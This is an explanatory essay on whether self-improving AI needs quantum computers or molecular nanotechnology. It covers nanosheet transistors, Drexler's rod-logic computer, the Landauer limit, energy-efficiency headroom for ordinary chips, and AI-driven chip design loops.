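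So far, AI has done more for quantum computers than they have for AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Quantum Computing* (Alexeev, Farag and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks that help to design and tune qubits and choose the pulses that control them. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum rewrites quantum programs so that they need fewer of the operations that are hard to perform. The review leaves out the use of quantum computers to improve AI, which it calls "longer-term and more speculative". Many of its authors work for Nvidia, which sells the GPUs that run such networks, but Hoefler and his co-authors, who worked for Microsoft, and Babbush and his co-authors, who worked for Google, came to a similar judgement. Both companies are trying to build quantum computers and would benefit if AI needed them.

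Neural networks can also serve as decoders. Lavasani and colleagues trained two on simulated errors and tested them on data from Helios. Both took a few hundred microseconds per round, fast enough to keep up with the machine. At distance 5, they left 29 and 37 errors uncorrected in 21,600 trials, while the best conventional decoder left 17. That decoder is usually too slow to use while the computer is running, but another conventional one left 18 and could keep up. AI was therefore useful but not essential here, and the record came from a conventional decoder.

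Quantum computers could still help AI indirectly. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses of quantum computers, because molecules obey quantum physics and a simulation needs little input data. Better simulations might lead to better materials for ordinary chips, which would make AI cheaper to train and run.

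## Is nanotechnology necessary?

Better chip materials are also one of the main promises of nanotechnology. The word has two meanings. In the broad sense, it covers any structure between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Parts of the transistors in computer chips have been that small for more than twenty years, so AI already depends on this *nanoelectronics* and does not have to wait for it. Molecular nanotechnology, which would place atoms or molecules individually, is still mostly a proposal. The popular claim makes sense only if it means this second kind.

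### How the newest transistors work

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A strip of silicon called the channel connects two contacts, the source and the drain. A thin insulator separates the channel from a third contact, the gate. A voltage on the gate draws electric charge into the channel, which lets current flow from source to drain. When the voltage drops, the current stops. Two switches in a row pass a current only if both are on, and combinations of such switches can add and multiply. An H100 has 80 billion transistors.

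For decades, engineers improved transistors mainly by shrinking them. *The Last Silicon Transistor* (Ye, Ernst and Khare, 2019) explains why this became harder. In a very short channel, the voltage between source and drain can open a path by itself, so current leaks through a switch that should be off. Engineers responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In 2011, Intel began selling chips with FinFETs, whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. The newest design splits the channel into a stack of flat *nanosheets* and puts the gate all the way around each one.

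A factory makes nanosheets in four main steps:

1. Grow thin layers of silicon and silicon germanium on top of one another, like a layer cake.
2. Cut the cake into narrow strips.
3. Dissolve the silicon germanium with a chemical that leaves silicon alone. The silicon sheets now hang like bridges between source and drain.
4. Coat the sheets on every side, first with an insulator and then with metal for the gate.

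The coating process can control the thickness of a layer to a single atom, but not the position of each atom within it. The factory uses light and chemicals to form billions of transistors at once, whereas molecular nanotechnology would put every atom in a planned position.

### What "2 nanometres" means

Nanosheets are the basis of what chipmakers call the 2-nanometre generation, but the number does not measure any part of the transistor. In TSMC's version, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart and the finest wires repeat every 26 nanometres.

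The journalist Samuel Moore traces how this happened in *The Node Is Nonsense*. A process was once named after the length of its transistors' gates, which was about half the distance from one wire to the next. Each generation shortened both lengths by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In the mid-1990s, the two lengths began to diverge. By 2011, Intel's 22-nanometre process had gates 26 nanometres long and fins 8 nanometres wide, and half the distance from one wire to the next was 40 nanometres. Chipmakers kept reducing the number in the name by about 30 percent a generation, from 3 to 2 to 1.4.

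The names make the end of progress look closer than it is, since 1 nanometre is only about five silicon atoms across. But shrinking has slowed. The distance between gates has fallen by only a fifth since 2018, when it was about 60 nanometres. Paolo Gargini, who led an industry roadmap, told Moore in 2020 that the light-based printing of chip patterns would reach its limit around 2029, and that stacking transistors would then be the only way to fit in more. Dronic's prediction that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 was therefore too early, but roughly right about the direction.

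Each generation still brings gains. The table combines TSMC's figures with those Tom's Hardware reports for N2, the first 2-nanometre process. N3E is a 3-nanometre process.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | late 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | late 2026 or 2027 |
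| A14 | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | 2028 |

The date for A16 is uncertain. International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* (2026) reported in August that mass production would start in the fourth quarter of 2026, while a company roadmap described in Clubic's *TSMC moins en verve ?* (2026) gives 2027. The difference may only reflect the months between preparing a production line and selling chips from it.

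A chip designer can get the full gain in speed or the full cut in power, but not both. Moving a design from N3E to A16 would roughly halve its power use at the same speed (0.64 × 0.8 is about 0.51). AI chips improve faster than this because designers also change the circuits, the memory and the number formats.

### Machines built atom by atom

In a talk in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman described the possibility of placing atoms one by one. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) also called for much smaller computers, with wires 10 to 100 atoms across, and suggested that a machine with millions of times as many parts could make judgements. Chipmakers have since made wires that narrow without placing atoms individually. A wire that fills half of a 26-nanometre spacing is about 50 copper atoms wide.

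The engineer Eric Drexler turned the idea into a research programme. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed that scientists learn to design proteins and use them to build machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions. In his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and his book *Nanosystems* (1992), he worked out what such machines could make, including a mechanical computer.

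This computer uses sliding rods instead of transistors. Each rod has knobs on it, and two rods cross at right angles. If the first rod has moved forward, its knob blocks the second, and if it has not, the second can slide. The position of a rod represents a 0 or a 1, so the crossing works as a logic gate, and enough gates can carry out any calculation. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the figures for Drexler's main design:

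- a million gates made of rods 1 nanometre wide
- a total size of about 400 nanometres in each direction
- about a billion operations a second
- a power consumption of about 60 billionths of a watt.

A million of these computers would perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, though the operations are not strictly comparable. Together they would fill a cube about 40 micrometres wide, narrower than most human hairs. They would use 0.06 watts, while the H100 uses more than 10,000 times as much.

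The design would save space and energy rather than time. Atoms are thousands of times heavier than electrons, and a push travels along a rod at the speed of sound, so Freitas thought electronic switches might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Heat would also be a problem, because a solid cubic centimetre of these computers would give off about a million watts. Drexler proposed pumping coolant through tiny channels at nearly the speed of sound.

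### The dispute with Smalley, and what chemists have built

Drexler concluded that no known physical law rules out such machines. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a form of carbon, disagreed in a 2001 article in *Scientific American*. He argued that many neighbouring atoms affect the outcome of a chemical reaction, so a machine would have to control all of them. The machine's "fingers" would themselves consist of atoms, so there would be no room for enough of them. They would also stick to the atoms they were supposed to release.

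Drexler replied in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between the two in 2003. Drexler said his proposal had never involved such fingers. He noted that enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells, already bring reactive parts together in the right positions. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler's machines would work in a vacuum or dry gas, where chemists had much less evidence of what was possible.

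Neither persuaded the other. Living cells are good evidence that molecular machines can exist, but not that machines made of stiff, diamond-like material can make almost anything. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make, and it recommended experiments.

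Researchers have placed single atoms and built simple molecular machines, but nothing close to Drexler's computer:

- In 1989, Don Eigler at IBM used the needle of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's name.
- In 1996, another IBM group slid ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper surface like beads on an abacus, as Freitas describes.
- In 2013, David Leigh's group at Manchester built a molecule that joins three amino acids in a set order. Each link takes hours, while a ribosome in a bacterium makes up to about 20 links a second.
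- In 2018, physicists at the University of Alberta made a logic gate from a few specially prepared atoms on a silicon surface.

In the 1990s, MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* predicted that the products of molecular manufacturing were probably "a few decades away". That estimate may still be right. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* acknowledges that earlier theoretical work gave only fragmentary answers about how to use molecular devices in practice. Self-improving AI would probably be far off if it needed this technology.

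### The least energy a calculation can take

AI might need molecular machines if ordinary chips were close to their limits. The most basic of these is the Landauer limit, named after Rolf Landauer of IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit always turns some energy into heat.

An imaginary memory with a single gas molecule in a box shows how much energy it takes to erase a bit. The molecule is in the left half of the box for a 0 and in the right half for a 1, and a partition keeps it there. To erase the bit, someone removes the partition and pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The memory then holds a 0, whatever it held before.

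The molecule resists the piston with an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *V* is the volume, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. Adding up the work as the volume falls by half gives

energy = *kT* × ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The limit applies to every kind of memory, because a memory that erased bits while releasing less heat would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

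An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, so each FLOP takes 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but the comparison exaggerates the room for improvement because a FLOP erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, which is typical, one FLOP takes about 15,000 switches. Each switch, with its share of the wiring, then uses about 5 × 10^−17 joules, or some 16,000 times the limit.

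### How much room ordinary chips have left

No ordinary chip could work at the Landauer limit, because the random motion of atoms would constantly flip its bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs between 10 and a few hundred times as much energy as the limit. Their example of the simplest useful circuit multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It takes about 300 transistors, about 30 of which switch in each operation. A practical chip also has to direct the calculation and might need 3,000 switches.

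Wires waste energy as well. Every time a signal changes, the chip has to charge or discharge a wire, and the energy this takes is proportional to

wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage^2.

Capacitance per metre, the amount of charge a metre of wire holds at a given voltage, has hardly changed in more than a decade. Shorter wires and lower voltages can still save energy. Reducing the voltage from 0.7 to 0.35 volts would cut the energy by three quarters, but at very low voltages a transistor's on and off states are no longer clearly distinct.

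Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range and combined them in thousands of random draws. Their central estimate is that ordinary chips can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as an H100, with an uncertainty range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. The energy efficiency of computing has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 20 years.

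The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, an H100 needs 35 times as much power for the same computation. A chip 200 times as efficient as the H100 would need 3.5 watts. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the improved chips would need 350 watts, more than the brain but less than one H100 uses. Ordinary electronics might therefore match the brain's efficiency, or come within a factor of about 20, without molecular machines.

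AI does not have to match it, either. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues give for American industry, an H100 uses 7 cents' worth of electricity an hour, a small part of the $2 an hour it cost to rent in early 2026. Over five years, the electricity costs about $3,000, while the chip itself cost about $30,000 in 2023. Poor energy efficiency makes AI more expensive and strains the electricity supply, but it does not prevent an AI from doing research.

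The 200-fold estimate is for digital chips that do not recover the energy used in each switching operation and have separate processors and memory. It leaves out neuromorphic chips, carbon nanotubes and several other alternatives.

### Alternatives between today's chips and molecular machines

**Stacked transistors.** Chips need two types of transistor, one that conducts with negative charge and one with positive. They normally sit side by side, but the Belgian research centre imec describes a design that saves area by stacking one on top of the other. Building a transistor usually requires about 900°C, but the upper layer has to form at about 500°C or it will damage the one below.

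IBM announced a chip with stacked transistors in June 2026. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* calls it a 0.7-nanometre technology, though the company acknowledges that its wires are not that width. The chip holds about 100 billion transistors in the area of a fingernail, roughly twice as many as IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021. IBM expects up to 50 percent more performance or 70 percent better energy efficiency. The Next Web (2026) notes that these are projections from research, not measurements of a product. IBM expects production in five years, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC A16 a 1,6 nm* (2026).

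**Carbon nanotubes** are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide, and Kurzweil's "best bet" to succeed silicon. Charge moves through them easily, so they could switch at lower voltages. Factories can also work with them at low temperatures, which makes it easier to stack layers of circuits. But some nanotubes always conduct, so they cannot act as switches, and removing them all is hard. Max Shulaker's group at MIT dealt with this partly by choosing circuits that tolerate a few bad tubes. In 2019, the group built a working 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors.

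Some **two-dimensional materials** are crystal sheets only three atoms thick. A transistor's gate can control such a thin channel very well, so little current leaks. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 transistors made with the two-dimensional material molybdenum disulfide. It ran at a few thousand clock cycles a second, compared with nearly two billion for an H100.

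**Reversible computing.** The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can avoid erasure by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to clear its memory. The circuit also has to recover the energy it puts into each wire, which it can do by changing the voltage gradually. The energy lost is then roughly proportional to

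1 ÷ the time taken for each change.

A circuit that runs ten times slower loses about a tenth as much energy per operation, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many chips. This isn't worthwhile while chips cost ten times as much as their electricity, but it would be if chips became very cheap. Drexler's mechanical computer relies on the same principle. Its gates lose less than a hundredth of the Landauer limit in each cycle, because each rod returns most of the energy used to move it.

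Researchers at Yokohama National University built a partly reversible 4-bit processor in 2020 from about 20,000 superconducting switches. It works only within a few degrees of absolute zero. The start-up Vaire Computing is developing a version in ordinary silicon and has made test chips that recover part of the energy they use.

The table compares these processors with silicon chips from two periods.

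| Processor | Year | Number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004, silicon | 1971 | 2,300 |
| Molybdenum disulfide, Fudan | 2025 | 5,900 |
| Carbon nanotubes, MIT | 2019 | 14,000 |
| Superconductors, Yokohama | 2020 | 20,000 |
| Nvidia H100, silicon | 2022 | 80,000,000,000 |

By this measure, the alternatives are where silicon was in the 1970s. They may advance faster than silicon did, because they can use many of the methods and machines developed for it. But AI that needed one of them would probably have to wait many years. Even a new device made of silicon can take a long time to reach mass production. Researchers in France demonstrated the nanosheet transistor in 2006, and TSMC started making it in volume in 2025.

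### Hardware as a product of self-improving AI

The popular claim treats new hardware as something AI must wait for, but AI could also help to create it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops. In the first, AI improves its own software. The other two involve hardware:

- In the **chip-technology loop**, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, which run better AI.
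- In the **chip-production loop**, AI and robots also build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows along with their quality.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because this work happens entirely on computers and AI companies have all the data. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to their apprentices. Factory work would come last, since it needs capable robots.

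As with software, each loop could accelerate if its return were above 1. Forethought estimates that each past doubling of research on computing hardware produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. An independent calculation gives a similar figure. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times per doubling of effort. Ideas became much harder to find, but each one improved chips so much that the return still looks high.

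On this basis, Forethought estimates about a 65 percent chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself, and about an 80 percent chance for chip production. The estimates assume that AI does all the work in the loop and that laws or conflicts do not interfere. The figure of five doublings also includes spending on laboratories and machines, which extra AI researchers would not provide. Forethought allows for this but still expects more than one doubling. The return to thinking alone could be much lower if experiments in chip factories are as hard to replace as large training runs may be.

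Forethought estimates that conventional methods could make chip technology about 100 times better, close to the 200-fold estimate for energy efficiency, and that approaching the Landauer limit could make it about a million times better. Producing more chips could multiply the world's computing power by a further 100,000 using energy available on Earth.

### AI in chip design

Some of the work in the chip-technology loop already uses AI. Google's AlphaChip decides where to put the large blocks of a chip. It places them one at a time, then receives a score based on how long and how crowded the wires are. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. Google has used it in several generations of its TPUs and says that in one generation, the wires in the blocks it placed were 6.2 percent shorter than in layouts by human experts.

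Researchers dispute the value of this method. In 2023, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that conventional software did as well or better in their tests. Google's researchers replied that the tests had left out the system's training on earlier chips and had given it much less computing power. Google still uses AlphaChip, which is evidence that it helps, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

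AlphaEvolve also helps design TPUs, which train and run the Gemini models it depends on. A weak version of the chip-technology loop therefore already exists, though only for parts of the design that a program can score.

### The delays in the factory

Even if AI could design a new chip in a day, each round of hardware improvement would still take several months because the chip has to be manufactured. A silicon wafer takes three months or more to go through its many processing steps, and the finished chips then need to be packaged and installed. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months, and smaller software improvements can take days.

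The time also depends on which part of the technology improves. Forethought points out that a factory can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay. An improvement to ASML's printing machines helps only after ASML builds new machines and chipmakers install them. The latest machines cost about $400 million each, according to Clubic. A new factory takes years to build. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

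Improvements in chip technology also apply only to new chips. If all the chips that companies added in 2025 had been twice as fast, their total computing power at the end of the year would have been 65 percent higher, at 33 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million.

These delays make a sudden hardware explosion unlikely at first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software and chip-technology loops are both too weak to accelerate, and growth depends on AI and robots building more factories. AI initially progresses at about the same pace as from 2020 to 2024, then speeds up over time. Even in this scenario, the most favourable to the view that AI lacks hardware, AI starts on ordinary chips and helps to make the rest of the hardware.

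Molecular nanotechnology may depend on AI in the same way. The route Drexler proposed in 1981 began with designing proteins, which was then far beyond anyone's ability. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins with computers, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Baker's group now also uses neural networks to design proteins. These programs run on GPUs and similar chips. Going from designed proteins to a molecular computer would still take a long series of laboratory experiments, and AI would have to wait for the results.
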